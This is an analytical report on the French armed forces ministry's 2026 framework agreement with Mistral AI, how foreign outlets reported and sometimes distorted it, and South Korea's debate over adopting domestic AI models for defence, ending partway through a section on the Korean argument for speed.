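# Foreign Reaction to France's Defence AI Agreement with Mistral, and South Korea's Calls for Domestic Models

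## The agreement between the French armed forces ministry and Mistral

On 8 January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced that it had awarded a framework agreement to Mistral AI, a Paris company that develops large language models, AI systems that read and write text. The agreement gives the French forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models, software and services. Foreign press and commentators saw it as a test of whether a middle power can equip its military with AI without American suppliers. In South Korea, the technology news outlet ZDNet Korea cited the agreement in arguing that Seoul should speed up its adoption of domestic models for defence.

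How much the French case can show depends on what France bought, and the public record on that is thin. It consists of a ministry announcement, a statement Mistral posted on LinkedIn, and press reports that draw on them.

### The company and the ministry's AI agency

Mistral was founded in 2023, according to razomua.media's *French Army Signs Contract With Mistral AI*. Its public chat assistant, Le Chat, had over a million downloads in its first two weeks, and the company had an alliance with the German defence start-up Helsing before the ministry's announcement, according to TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal*. Its core products are foundation models, which are large AI models that a developer trains on broad data and users then adapt to many tasks. Mistral's models handle several languages, images and computer code, and the company also sells tools that extract text, handwriting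 and tables from scanned documents.

Some of these models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers set during training) and run the models on their own machines. Others are proprietary and available only on Mistral's terms. The forces could have downloaded an open-weight model without a framework agreement if its licence allowed their use. Much of what they gain from the agreement therefore presumably comes from the proprietary models, the software around them and the help of Mistral's engineers. The January reports refer to Mistral's models without naming any.

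AMIAD, the ministry's agency for defence AI (*Agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense*), is the responsible body on the ministry's side. The ministry created it in May 2024 as part of a new AI strategy. In September 2025 the ministry published an interview with the agency's director on its English site, titled *Bertrand Rondepierre*. Rondepierre admitted that the ministry's ability to put AI into production for weapons systems had been "quite limited". AMIAD was to fix this by hiring 300 people by 2026, three-quarters of them in technical jobs, so that the ministry would have its own experts and would not have to rely solely on manufacturers for any project.

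### From a statement of intent to a contract

AMIAD and Mistral signed their first agreement on 4 March 2025, when the agency opened a research centre on the campus of the École polytechnique, an engineering school near Paris. Rondepierre signed for the agency and Guillaume Lample, Mistral's co-founder and chief scientist, signed for the company. The minister, Sébastien Lecornu, attended. The document was a *protocole d'accord*, roughly a memorandum of understanding, which states an intent to cooperate and usually involves no binding orders or payment.

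According to the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche de l'Agence ministérielle* (2025), AMIAD and Mistral would do joint research on multimodal models (which work with images or sound as well as text), robotics, automation, and models that run on board a vehicle or device. They would also "industrialise" certain products for French defence, meaning they would turn general commercial products into ones the forces can use and maintain on a large scale. The ministry gave no funding figure for the cooperation. The €15 million mentioned in the same release was for a new defence institute on the campus.

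The ministry notified the framework agreement nine months later, on 16 December 2025, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*, which cites the ministry's press release of 8 January 2026. Notification is when a French public buyer formally tells the chosen supplier that the contract is concluded, so the agreement was about three weeks old when the public heard of it. The research cooperation continued alongside the contract. In April 2026, Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* still listed the same research themes in the present tense.

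### The terms

The agreement covers the armed forces, the ministry's directorates and services, and affiliated public bodies, according to Marchandon's Reuters report of 8 January, *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*. The report names three of these bodies: the atomic energy commission (CEA), the aerospace research office (ONERA) and the navy's hydrographic and oceanographic service (SHOM), which works with data on the seas and coasts. The agreement is therefore broader than a purchase for one weapon or headquarters, and could cover staff officers, procurement lawyers and aerospace researchers.

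These users can access Mistral's models, software and services. DefenseMirror's *Mistral AI Wins French Defence Deal to Deploy Advanced AI Systems* (2026) also lists access to the company's scientists and engineers. Mistral also said that it would fine-tune models on defence data. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a user's own data, adjusting its parameters slightly so that it handles the vocabulary and documents of that field better. In an army, these documents might be orders, maintenance logs or intelligence notes.

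Fine-tuning makes it more important where the models run. A model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training text, so anyone who holds a model fine-tuned on classified documents may also hold some of the secrets. Mistral said it would deploy its products on France's own infrastructure. In this arrangement, called on-premises deployment, the model runs on machines the customer controls. The text users type stays on the ministry's network, and the model can keep working if the connection to the supplier fails. An ordinary cloud service sends every question to a data centre outside the customer's control, and the supplier can change or withdraw the model.

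Mistral's statement, as Marchandon quotes it, does not identify the machines that will run the models. The ministry has at least two plausible places to run them: computing capacity on its internal network (intradef) and Asgard, a supercomputer for classified work at Mont-Valérien, on the western edge of Paris. Army Recognition also mentions private-cloud deployment, but this may describe what Mistral offers customers generally rather than what the ministry chose.

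AMIAD steers the agreement. The reports do not describe its day-to-day work, but its stated purpose suggests that it gives the ministry technical staff who can judge which model suits which job and how well it works. Without them, the ministry would have to take the supplier's word. Army Recognition reports that the agreement lasts three years, which would take it to December 2028 if the term began at notification. Models change a good deal in three years, and it is not public whether the ministry is entitled to everything Mistral releases in that time.

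### How the agreement turns into orders

A framework agreement is a contract that fixes the supplier, terms and duration in advance and leaves individual orders for later. It need not commit the buyer to spend a given sum, so the ministry may spend very little if its services have no use for Mistral's tools. If SHOM wanted a tool for searching decades of survey reports, without a framework agreement it might have to write a specification, invite bids, compare them and negotiate a contract. With one, much of that work is already done. SHOM describes the job, the ministry places an order on the agreed terms, and Mistral delivers and bills for that order.

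For example, a French notice on TED, the European Union's register of public tenders, describes a framework agreement for computers and accessories. The state expects to need between 18,000 and 26,700 machines and gives an estimated total value, but both figures are marked "sans engagement" (without commitment). The notice lists a maximum value separately. Bidders can see how much the state might buy and the most it can spend, and the state can still buy less than it estimated.

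No comparable figures are public for the Mistral agreement. Army Recognition describes the value as undisclosed, and the reports give no expected volume of orders, guaranteed minimum or ceiling. The French state does not always withhold such figures. In the same month as the Mistral notification, SatNews' *Airbus Defence and Space Awarded €50 Million Framework to Integrate Sovereign AI* (2025) reported the value of a framework contract under which Airbus will integrate AI into French weapon and information systems. Without a public figure for the Mistral agreement, its size cannot be compared with that of foreign contracts. The whole ministry has a right of access to the models, but this does not show that the whole ministry uses them.

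Any limits on use are also undisclosed. Outsiders cannot tell whether Mistral's terms exclude any military purpose, whether the ministry has ruled out particular tasks such as choosing targets, or who would settle a disagreement about either. Army Recognition argues that the agreement's undisclosed value matters less than the "institutional signal", France's wish to include a domestic AI industry in its defence planning. That may be right about French intentions, but a foreign government deciding whether to copy the deal would want to know the price and the conditions.

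The ministry has since changed how it buys some kinds of AI. On 19 June 2026 the minister, Catherine Vautrin, designated defence AI an essential security interest, a status that opens exceptional buying procedures under European law. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *La France désigne l'intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026) explains that ordinary procurement struggles to combine speed, leading technology and trusted suppliers. Vautrin expected some delays to shrink from months to weeks, and put AMIAD in charge of carrying out the decision. The designation covers AI built into systems that allow the use or suppression of force. That would include a robot that carries weapons but probably not a tool that summarises memos, for which a framework agreement remains the obvious way to buy quickly. France's arms procurement agency, the DGA, is also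 reviewing its contract clauses to make AI easier to integrate, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026).

### In what sense the arrangement is sovereign

Writing about the deal often uses the phrase "sovereign AI", which in its plainest sense means AI that a state can run, change and keep running without another state's permission. Writers differ on whether this requires a domestic developer. Army Recognition treats the supplier's nationality as central, on the grounds that a French company lets the ministry avoid structural dependence on American providers and exposure to American cloud and data laws that reach beyond US borders.

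For Rondepierre, sovereignty means mastering the technology through people who know how to develop it, and "it is not realistic to want to produce everything ourselves." If France loses access to a technology, its own people should be able to do the work. A French supplier helps with that, but a ministry without engineers would depend on Mistral much as it would on any other supplier.

The arrangement is far from self-sufficient because it relies on American hardware. *France's Military AI Ambitions* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that Hewlett-Packard designed the Asgard machine, which runs on Nvidia chips. The French company Orange manages the software layer, and France has full control of the operation. The commentary concludes that France may achieve operational autonomy for its military but is unlikely to become technologically independent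 in every area.

The Mistral agreement seems to reduce France's dependence on foreign suppliers without ending it. If the models run where Mistral said they would, no foreign government can switch them off remotely, and a French company can alter them in France. But larger models need more chips, and for a machine like Asgard those still come from an American company. In June 2026, the ministry spoke of controlling the dependencies to which it consents, not of having none.

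### What the forces do with the models

In January, Army Recognition inferred from Mistral's product range that the first uses would be staff work: summarising reports, translating manuals, searching maintenance records and sorting captured documents. By autumn, the reported uses were more varied. *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026), an interview with AMIAD's technical deputy director, Alain Droniou, for the French technology site Numerama, lists three: drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions, and running Pendragon, AMIAD's project for a combat unit of autonomous robots.

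*L'IA enjeux de défense*, the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' press kit for the Paris AI summit, divides defence AI into administrative, operational and embedded systems. The partnership now has an example of each, and their risks are very different. A lawyer can catch a bad clause in a draft contract before anyone signs it, and a naval staff can reject a poor plan before a ship sails, but there may be much less time to step in when a robot is in the field.

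Pendragon also goes furthest beyond what the January reports described. Robotics was already part of the March 2025 research programme, and on the day that programme was signed, Lecornu gave AMIAD a project for autonomous robots that work as a pack, apparently Pendragon. The work may therefore rest on the research cooperation and have little to do with the framework agreement. Listed uses are not necessarily in daily service either, since the press kit's total of more than 400 AI use cases in the ministry ranges from bare ideas to systems that the forces already operate. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reports that Mistral is also involved, with Thales and Safran, in the command software Arcadia. *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »* (Lausson, 2026) puts Arcadia's entry into service at the end of 2027 at the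 earliest.

A different tool, the ministry's in-house assistant GenIAl.intradef, may have far more users. It is the one with a published figure, which RSIS puts at over 100,000 users by April 2026. The ministry opened it to all civilian and military staff in early 2025, after a trial of several months. It runs on the intradef network and answers questions, helps with drafting, summarises and translates documents, transcribes recordings and turns images of text into editable files. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Le ministère des Armées se dote d'une plateforme d'IA générative multiservices* (2025) credits the data and AI centre of the ministry's administrative secretariat with developing it, working with the armed forces staff and the DGA. AMIAD was one of several bodies that helped bring it into service.

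The ministry's release does not support counting those 100,000 people as users of Mistral's models. It mentions a conversational model adapted to the ministry's vocabulary but names no outside supplier, and the platform was running almost a year before the framework agreement. Readers could read a link to Mistral into the RSIS account because it introduces the platform straight after a sentence on the ministry's preference for the company.

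## What the foreign press reported, and what it added

Most of the foreign coverage is based on a six-paragraph Reuters report of 8 January 2026. Leo Marchandon, writing from Gdansk, summarised the ministry's announcement and Mistral's LinkedIn post. He covered who could use the models, AMIAD's oversight, Mistral's promise to deploy on French infrastructure, and the earlier cooperation agreement, and ended with a line from Rondepierre about preparing the forces "for future challenges". He did not give a price or duration, describe any military task, or mention the United States.

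Other outlets carried Marchandon's report within hours. The Malaysian newspaper The Star ran it, and Inside Telecom and the websites of at least two radio stations reprinted it almost word for word. One of the stations time-stamped its copy 8:44 that morning. News sites often take agency copy through an automatic feed, so a reprint in Malaysia is weak evidence that anyone there cared about French procurement. Someone counting search results could still mistake the copies of this six-paragraph item for worldwide interest.

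### The trade press in January

The technology site TechRepublic repeated the Reuters facts the next day and added motives for them. Mistral had promised to deploy on "France's own infrastructure". TechRepublic paraphrased this to say the technology would run entirely on French systems "rather than on foreign or commercial cloud platforms", a contrast absent from the Mistral sentence it quotes. The site added that France wanted less exposure to foreign jurisdictions, and that fine-tuned models could help with logistics, intelligence analysis and simulation. These are reasonable guesses, but the article credits some of its points to unnamed "officials" and "defence analysts", and readers cannot easily tell the announcement from the commentary.

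Generation Digital's *Mistral AI wins French defence AI framework agreement*, a vendor's blog post of 9 January, openly summarised Reuters and added that the deal reinforced "sovereign AI control". A day later the defence news site DefenseMirror illustrated its item with a picture credited to Generation Digital. But DefenseMirror also mentioned access to Mistral's scientists and engineers, which Reuters had left out, so its writer had probably read Mistral's statement. The Defense Post's *Mistral AI Arms France With Advanced AI for Defense Ops* is shorter still, with two sentences of summary, one quotation from Mistral, and a link to the full story in a sister publication, Military AI.

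### The second wave in March

A long article by Army Recognition, a defence news site based in Belgium, revived interest. The article is undated, but a blog copied its opening in March 2026. It gave the notification date and the three-year term, which Reuters had not reported. The rest was mostly the site's own argument that faster staff work would shorten the French Army's "observe-orient-decide-act cycle", a standard military model of how a commander takes in a situation and responds to it. Army Recognition was fairly careful. It wrote that the value lay in staff work "rather than automating lethal action", and it marked its list of likely uses as an inference.

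On 31 March, the Canadian site Tech Newsday condensed Army Recognition's article, with less care, in *France taps Mistral AI for sovereign defence AI rollout* (2026). It opened by saying the ministry "has awarded" a contract, as if this had just happened. Army Recognition had given the date of the ministry's press release several paragraphs down, but the condensed version dropped it and kept only a mention that notification took place in December 2025. A reader who had missed the January reports would have taken the deal for that week's news.

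Tech Newsday also attributed Army Recognition's claims to the ministry. Army Recognition had written, in its own voice, that the deal gave the army tools to speed up data exploitation, staff work and operational decisions. Tech Newsday introduced the same list with "According to the ministry, the goal is", and described the uses that Army Recognition had inferred as "immediate use cases" and "applications". So by the end of March, a published article made the French ministry appear to have promised faster decisions in the field, based on a Belgian website's reading of a product catalogue.

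An undated article in the Ukrainian outlet razomua.media seems to belong to the same wave of coverage, since it includes the three-year term and the private clouds that Army Recognition mentioned. It opens with a corporal who spends hours on an intelligence report that Mistral "promises" to process in minutes. The article cites no source for this promise, though it presents it as the ministry's reasoning. It also interprets the inclusion of the atomic energy commission and the aerospace research office as bringing AI into France's nuclear and aviation defence infrastructure. However, both bodies do a good deal of research unrelated to running weapons, and their right to order software gives little indication of which systems it will affect.

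Antara's *Mistral AI Signs Defense Deal with France*, written for an Indian technology site, placed the agreement in the context of a European backlash over OpenAI. According to the article, Mistral's systems run only on infrastructure that "French and European authorities" maintain, whereas Mistral had mentioned only France. The difference is large for classified material, because another government's staff can access the machines they maintain.

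The table sets out the main accounts. A dash marks an outlet whose home country is unclear.

| Outlet | Country | Date | Frame | Claim added to the official statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters (Marchandon) | United Kingdom | 8 January 2026 | Contract award | None |
| TechRepublic | United States | 9 January 2026 | National control of data | France wants to limit exposure to foreign jurisdictions; several possible uses |
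| DefenseMirror | – | 10 January 2026 | Strategic autonomy | The deal strengthens French autonomy (no source given) |
| The Defense Post | – | Undated | Stronger defence | None of substance |
| Antara, for Analytics Insight | India | Undated | European independence from US technology | European authorities also maintain the infrastructure |
| Army Recognition | Belgium | About March 2026 | Faster staff work and decisions | Likely army uses; avoidance of dependence on US providers |
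| Tech Newsday | Canada | 31 March 2026 | A new contract for faster decisions | The ministry itself set the goal of faster decisions |
| razomua.media | Ukraine | Undated | Precedent for the EU | Influence on other NATO armies; possible effect on intelligence for Ukraine |
| RSIS | Singapore | 8 April 2026 | Sovereignty and its limits | Foreign hardware caps what France can achieve |

### Independence, precedent and speed

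Of the ideas the press added, independence is the best supported by statements from the French side. Mistral AI wrote in April that its research cooperation with AMIAD was "ensuring France's technological independence". In a release about its own French contract, Airbus (2025) described AMIAD as a body meant to help France "avoid dependence on other nations". Neither text singles out the United States. Journalists and commentators drew that connection themselves, which is easy to do because the leading alternatives to Mistral include OpenAI and Google. It is less clear that the ministry considered and rejected those alternatives. razomua.media wrote that France was "deliberately choosing" a domestic company over American ones, but none of these accounts mentions a rival bid or a comparison of models.

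The claim of a "precedent for the entire EU" is harder to defend. razomua.media argues that the French ministry's endorsement will help Mistral in talks with other NATO armies that have to decide whether to "buy American or build European". But each government could buy from Mistral under its own rules, without any EU involvement, and the agreement legally binds nobody outside France. France and Germany had also shown interest in Mistral before the announcement, stating that they intended to work with it and the German software company SAP on AI for public administration.

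In October 2026 La Lettre reported that France had failed to win European funding for Arcadia, the command software in which Mistral takes part. The shortlisted bidders included about ten manufacturers from several countries, yet the project was judged too typically French for the time being. Arcadia is separate from the framework agreement, and the refusal does not stop another army from buying Mistral's models. But it is the nearest thing so far to a test of whether Brussels counts a French military AI project involving Mistral as European, and it suggests that French choices do not automatically become European ones.

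The software could plausibly speed up a headquarters' work, but the size of the effect is unknown. No outlet reported a measurement from a French unit, before or after adoption. If a headquarters needs six hours to get from incoming reports to an order, and spends two of them reading and translating, software that halves that reading time would save one hour. Officers would still have to debate the options. Someone would also have to check the summary, which would use up part of the saved hour, because language models sometimes produce fluent but false statements. Army Recognition accepted that hallucination, bias and contaminated data make human validation necessary.

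razomua.media did raise one point that the others missed. The ministry announced no mechanism for an independent audit, so AMIAD, which steers the agreement, will also be the body that judges how well it works. If the ministry later reports that the tools save time, outsiders would have good reason to ask who measured it and how.

### The $14 billion that was not a contract

The technology site WebProNews made the plainest error in the coverage. Its headline put the deal at about $14 billion, which was roughly investors' valuation of Mistral as a whole.

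When investors buy a stake in a private company, the amount they pay and the share they receive imply a price for the whole company, which is its valuation. If €3 billion buys one-seventh of a company, the company is worth €21 billion on paper. Investors paid only €3 billion in that deal, and none of the €21 billion is customer spending. A contract's value is the amount the buyer pays, or may pay, for goods and services.

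Mistral's valuation is easy to confuse with the price of the deal. Reuters had no price to report, so a writer who wants to convey the scale of the news may use the number usually attached to Mistral's name. TechRepublic's article has a headline about a French military deal and ends with facts about the company, including its "impressive valuation of $14 billion". The sentence is correct, but "a $14 billion company wins a military deal" could easily be shortened to "a $14 billion military deal". It is not known whether WebProNews worked from TechRepublic or from something similar. The same passage in TechRepublic gives the dates of the Franco-German project with SAP, 2026 to 2030, which could easily be misreported as the term of the military agreement.

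Comparing the $14 billion figure with Mistral's revenue would have exposed the mistake. Over three years, the supposed contract would have been worth about $4.7 billion a year. TIME (2026) put Mistral's annualized revenue in early 2026 at $400 million, from more than 100 large corporate clients and several governments, so the contract alone would have brought in nearly twelve times as much. It would also have far exceeded the French defence AI budget, which Army Recognition gives as €130 million (around $150 million) for 2024.

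Later in the year Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to Resilience Media. Its agreement with the French armed forces did not change, so the headline was wrong to treat the company's valuation as the value of the contract.

No correct figure can replace it, since the agreement's value is undisclosed and its eventual cost depends on later orders. Even a published figure would need care. Airbus said its December 2025 framework contract was for "up to €50 million", but the SatNews headline called it a "€50 Million Framework", presenting the maximum as the price.

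### How much of this was reporting

Very little of the foreign coverage was independent. Reuters worked from official statements, and DefenseMirror and The Defense Post seem to have done the same. Army Recognition went back to the ministry's release and found details that Reuters had omitted, and it was the only later news account to add much factual information. Tech Newsday then relied on Army Recognition, and razomua.media probably did too. None of these outlets quoted its own interview with a French official, an officer who had used the tools, or a competing supplier. The more informative reporting came months later from French publications such as Numerama and La Lettre, when foreign readers had mostly stopped following the story.

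Because the ten articles derive from two official texts, they are not ten independent pieces of evidence. If the ministry's release had contained a mistake, all ten would probably have repeated it.

Original coverage in other languages is scarce. Brief searches in German, Japanese, Chinese, Ukrainian and Korean turned up no news report devoted to the agreement, though ZDNet Korea mentioned it to support an argument about Seoul's own policy. These searches may have missed articles, especially in paywalled newspapers, and the German press had reason to take an interest because of Mistral's ties to Helsing and SAP. The photo caption in razomua.media's English article is still in Ukrainian, so a Ukrainian version may well exist. Nothing found here supports claims about national opinion in Germany or Japan. An Indian website's article on European independence likewise gives only one writer's view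 of Europe.

### The analysis from Singapore

The most developed foreign analysis found so far is the RSIS commentary of 8 April 2026, by Marine Ourahli, a senior analyst at the school, and Maÿlis Mennesson, a research intern there. It examines the policy behind France's preference for domestic models and whether that policy can deliver what French leaders say they want. It mentions Mistral in one sentence, as the domestic developer whose models France has favoured over those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and does not discuss the framework agreement. Like other papers in its series, it presents its writers' views, not an official position of RSIS or Singapore.

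In November 2025 the French government replaced Emmanuel Chiva, an entrepreneur with a background in AI, as head of the arms procurement agency. His successor, Patrick Pailloux, had run the national cybersecurity agency and had been technical director of the foreign intelligence service. Ourahli and Mennesson, writing for RSIS, interpret this as a shift from experimenting with AI to securing it and making it a permanent part of the forces. The war in Ukraine contributed to the shift by convincing French planners that they need systems that keep working under attack or with poor connections. One appointment is weak evidence for a change of strategy, since governments replace agency heads for many reasons, but the interpretation is consistent with the ministry's move from a research accord to a supply agreement within the same year.

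Ourahli and Mennesson describe France's method as building AI into platforms that French companies already make. In 2024, Safran bought Preligens, which uses AI to analyse satellite and other geographic data. Thales and the shipbuilder Naval Group are working together on AI for naval combat systems. Dassault's Rafale fighter would use AI developed under French standards. Ourahli and Mennesson call this vertical integration, meaning that the companies that make the ship or aircraft also control its AI and the data used to train it. A Mistral language model only partly fits this approach, because it comes from a young company outside the traditional arms industry and is used in offices as well as in weapons.

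France's second aim, which matters more to foreign governments, is to become an alternative supplier of military AI for countries that would rather not choose between the United States and China. The commentary describes this "third way" as a strategy of differentiation, because France cannot match either power in scale but can shape standards and offer technology from outside their spheres of influence.

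Both aims are limited mainly by what the software depends on. Ourahli and Mennesson list capital markets, advanced chips and computing infrastructure, and their main example is the Asgard supercomputer, which has an American design and American chips. They report that the ministry's response is to apply strict data security rules to foreign suppliers now and to build European hardware in the long run. Mistral's later fundraising, which Resilience Media called the largest ever by a European technology company, slightly weakens the point about capital. The point about chips still holds, and money raised in Europe may well be spent on more chips from American companies.

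From this they conclude that France is pursuing "bounded sovereignty", in which the armed forces control how their systems run and who sees the data, but the country still depends on foreign suppliers for some parts. The idea is more useful than the press's talk of independence because it directs attention to particular dependencies. If Washington blocked sales of advanced chips to France, Asgard would probably keep running for some time, but the ministry would struggle to expand or replace it. Losing access to a model that runs only in an American company's data centre could stop work the same day.

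The weakness of bounded sovereignty is that almost any country could claim it. The commentary defines sovereignty as a capacity to "manage interdependence" but sets no threshold below which a state lacks it. A government that rented every model from abroad under a well-drafted contract might say that it was managing its interdependence too. The commentary also doesn't address a related problem with the third way. A country that buys a French system running on Nvidia chips adds a dependence on France to the one it already has on the United States.

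Some of the commentary's supporting details are also shaky. It gives the defence AI budget as $150 million and then reports a plan to double it to $2.3 billion, which would be about fifteen times as much. The smaller figure may cover one year and the larger one the whole 2024–2030 programme, since Army Recognition gives €130 million for 2024 alone. The commentary also cites Pendragon as AI with "tangible impact" for the military, but describes it as a project that still only "aims to create" a unit of autonomous robots. Neither problem weakens the argument about hardware, which depends on who built Asgard and who makes its chips.

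## The South Korean argument for domestic defence AI models

In January 2026 ZDNet Korea cited France's agreement with Mistral as a reason for South Korea to adopt domestic AI models for defence faster. Domestic models are those developed by a country's own companies or institutes. Only the article's conclusion is certain, not its author, exact date, sources or wording. The steps of the argument below therefore come from what other Koreans wrote and said later in the year, and ZDNet Korea may have reached its conclusion differently.

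In its fullest form the argument goes like this:

1. France has equipped its forces with a national model.
2. Military AI built on American technology leaves South Korea exposed.
3. Korean companies already have models that the forces could use.
4. The defence ministry should therefore adopt those models faster.

The claims about France, exposure and Korean models are partly factual, and the evidence for them is uneven. The recommendation is a judgement. Even if all three claims were true, they would not justify it if slow procurement rules, rather than doubts about Korean models, were holding the ministry back.

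### What the French example supports

The claim that France has equipped its forces with a national model goes further than the agreement Marchandon reported, which gives them access to Mistral's products.

ZDNet Korea's later coverage was also more cautious. In November, ten months after the Mistral announcement, Kim Dong-won reported in *프랑스, 국방 AI 자립 나선다…국제센터 설립 추진* (김, 2026) that the French ministry was still gathering specialists and equipment to develop and run its own AI for analysing military information. The article covered an international centre for defence AI that France wants to open in Rennes in summer 2027. The centre had no settled budget or list of participating countries. Kim described France as still trying to reduce its dependence on American companies. He mentioned South Korea's new defence AI hubs but did not urge anyone to buy Korean models.

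The order of France's steps also matters to a country that wants to copy them. The ministry set up AMIAD and began joint research with Mistral before concluding the framework agreement, so it had its own engineers to judge what it was buying. RSIS points to an older advantage, a large defence industry on which France can build national AI. South Korea's large arms industry gives it a reasonably similar advantage. But buying faster would not by itself give the Korean ministry the in-house expertise that the French ministry had before the agreement.

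### The case against borrowed AI

The worry about American technology combines two risks: that US authorities might read Korean data, and that Washington might cut off the service.

Lee Jung-woo, a Berlin-based columnist, discusses the first in *A 33-Year-Old Startup Founder Next to Lee Jae-yong*, a piece for the Korean business outlet Bizhankook (비즈한국). Lee points to the CLOUD Act, a US law that covers data American companies hold on servers abroad. Lee says design data that a defence company processes on an American cloud falls under US jurisdiction, even if the servers are in Seoul. This is broadly right about jurisdiction, but the authorities need a warrant or a similar order, and the American company must hold or control the data. If a model runs on the ministry's own machines and its developer has no access to them, Washington can demand little under the act, whatever the developer's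 nationality.

Choi Eun-soo, chief executive of the Korean AI company Intellivix, focuses on the second risk. In a July column for the Electronic Times, *[최은수의 AI와 뉴비즈] 〈45〉폭탄이 된 '빌려 쓰는 AI'…'소버린 AI'가 답이다* (최, 2026), Choi calls "borrowed" AI a bomb and sovereign AI the answer, writing that nobody can put an engine in a tank if someone else can switch it off remotely. According to Choi, the market's question for two years was which model was strongest, but now it is who has the authority to cut off access.

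Choi offers three recent cases of unequal strength. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 for further tests with US officials but later released it widely, and the White House denied that it needed formal approval. Chinese authorities discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies, but were only considering them at the time of the column. The strongest case is the American order in June that made Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Foreign nationals later regained access to Fable 5. Mythos 5, which specialises in security work and is probably the model a defence ministry would miss more, stayed restricted mainly to certain trusted institutions.

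These events make a cut-off a practical possibility. Koreans can reasonably disagree about how likely Washington would be to cut off a treaty ally in a crisis, when the two armies would presumably be fighting together. Kim cites a Reuters report that President Trump's repeated talk of leaving NATO has made Europeans warier of American technology. South Korea is not in NATO, but its security depends on a similar American promise.

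Choi runs a South Korean AI company and the column recommends South Korean AI, which is a reason to check the examples but not to dismiss them. The most direct reply is that a ministry could avoid much of the danger by running a foreign model on its own hardware, since Choi's cases concern access that the developer or its government still controls.

### Whether Korean models are ready

The claim that Korean companies already have usable models comes mostly from the companies themselves. Lee (2026), in *AI model rivalry expands into defense sector*, reported for the Korea Times that two companies, Naver Cloud and NC AI, were pursuing the military market with their own models. According to *[AI는 지금] 네이버클라우드, 국방 AI 본게임 채비…AIDC·FDE 카드 꺼냈다* (장, 2026), Naver Cloud, the cloud and AI arm of the Korean search company Naver, set up a dedicated defence unit in June and offered a package that included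 models, a data centre reserved for defence, computing at the front line and engineers who work alongside the customer.

That is evidence of supply, but nobody has published results from Korean units showing how well the models do military work. The iNews24 article *왜 네이버가 국방에?* (최, 2026) covered a seminar that Naver Cloud held in Seoul on 18 September for officials of the defence ministry, the joint chiefs of staff and the services. Yu Kyung-bum, who heads the company's defence business, called sovereign AI in defence "not a choice but a condition of survival", but also acknowledged that Naver Cloud is a newcomer to the field.

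Naver's plan implies that its general models are not ready for the most sensitive work. The company would first train what it calls a semi-finished model outside the military network, using public data and unclassified military data. Its engineers would then bring the model and their tools into the closed network and finish training it on classified data. The military would first use the model for logistics, education and administration, where it already has data and can measure results, and extend it to other work if it did well.

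This arrangement exists because Korean developers rarely see real military data. They use synthetic or foreign public data instead, which can make a model less effective and less safe in the field. The forces keep their own data in separate systems that often cannot exchange it. A faster purchase would not solve that problem by itself, but it might force work on it to begin.

The plan is sensible, but very little of it depends on the model being Korean. Mistral has promised France much the same thing and could in principle offer it to South Korea. Naver's advantages would be practical. Its Korean staff might get security clearance more easily, and it has long experience with Korean text. Yu also wants the ministry to pay for a subscription instead of buying one finished system, so that the models keep improving. The forces would then control their data and models but rely on Naver for every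 improvement. This is a mild form of supplier lock-in, in which a buyer cannot change supplier without heavy cost or loss of function.

Some companies are open about their commercial interest. *네이버는 지휘통제, SKT는 특화 LLM···IT 기업의 '국방 AI' 출사표* (유, 2026) reported in December that Korean IT companies see the security limits on foreign AI in defence as a business opportunity. Those limits also shield Korean suppliers from foreign competition. The defence ministry shares the companies' general aim. It announced in September that it would build up its own "sovereign AI", according to *국방부, '소버린 AI'·국방AI법으로 신뢰 기반 구축 나선다* (오, 2026). The ministry has less to gain than a vendor from supporting this aim, but its support does not show how well the products work.

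### A third supplier

South Korea could reduce its dependence on the United States by building its own models, or by buying them from a third country. In June, Jang Yoo-mi of ZDNet Korea reported in *[유미's 픽] 미·중 AI 패권 틈새 노린 코히어·미스트랄AI…소버린 AI 경쟁 본격화* (장, 2026) that Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere are presenting themselves as alternatives for governments and regulated industries that trust neither American nor Chinese technology. Both companies are headquartered outside the United States and China. An unnamed industry source told Jang that American companies carry the risk of government access under the CLOUD Act, while Chinese models worry Western customers on security grounds.

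The case for a third supplier is that the customer keeps its data without paying for a national model. Chang Hwa-jin, who heads Cohere's business in Asia and the Pacific and so has a commercial interest in the argument, told Jang that customers can install the company's models in their own cloud or on their own premises, which makes costs predictable and leaves them in control of the data. Chang thinks that countries such as Canada, Germany and South Korea could together create a meaningful alternative to the two leading powers. Jang's article is mainly about export markets in the Middle East and Southeast Asia, and does not suggest that the Korean army should buy from either company.

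Supporters of domestic models can fairly reply that a Canadian or French supplier still answers to a foreign government, and that Seoul would have less influence over what the supplier develops next. That objection applies to any foreign supplier, whereas the case against American technology began with specific things Washington can do and has done. Someone who objects to Mistral has to show that Paris would cut South Korea off, or that updates would stop coming when they were needed, and Choi's examples involve only the United States and China.

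Lee Seung-hyun, who promotes AI for the Korean company Liner, gave Jang a different reason to keep developing AI at home. Lee argues that South Korea should go beyond defending its own market and use development loans and aid to take Korean AI to other countries, so that it can help set global standards. On this view, Mistral is a competitor, and its early start should worry South Korea. Lee's aim is industrial, though, and a model that helps exports is not necessarily the best one for a Korean military headquarters.

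In July, Naver Cloud signed a partnership with Mistral to sell AI to manufacturers, which *네이버클라우드, 佛 미스트랄AI와 제조 AI 혁신…“미국 빅테크와 경쟁* (강, 2026) presents as a way to compete with large American technology companies. Naver can consistently want foreign partners in manufacturing and none in defence. Still, this leading Korean seller of sovereign AI evidently does not think that every useful model has to be its own.

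### Speed first

Another group in the Korean debate cares most about how soon the forces can use AI and says little about where it comes from. On 6 July, Yoo Yong-won, a People Power Party lawmaker, hosted a defence AI conference at the National Assembly. ZDNet Korea covered it in *국방 AI 골든타임, 핵심은 ‘속도전’…"먼저 통합하는 쪽이 주도권* (류, 2026).

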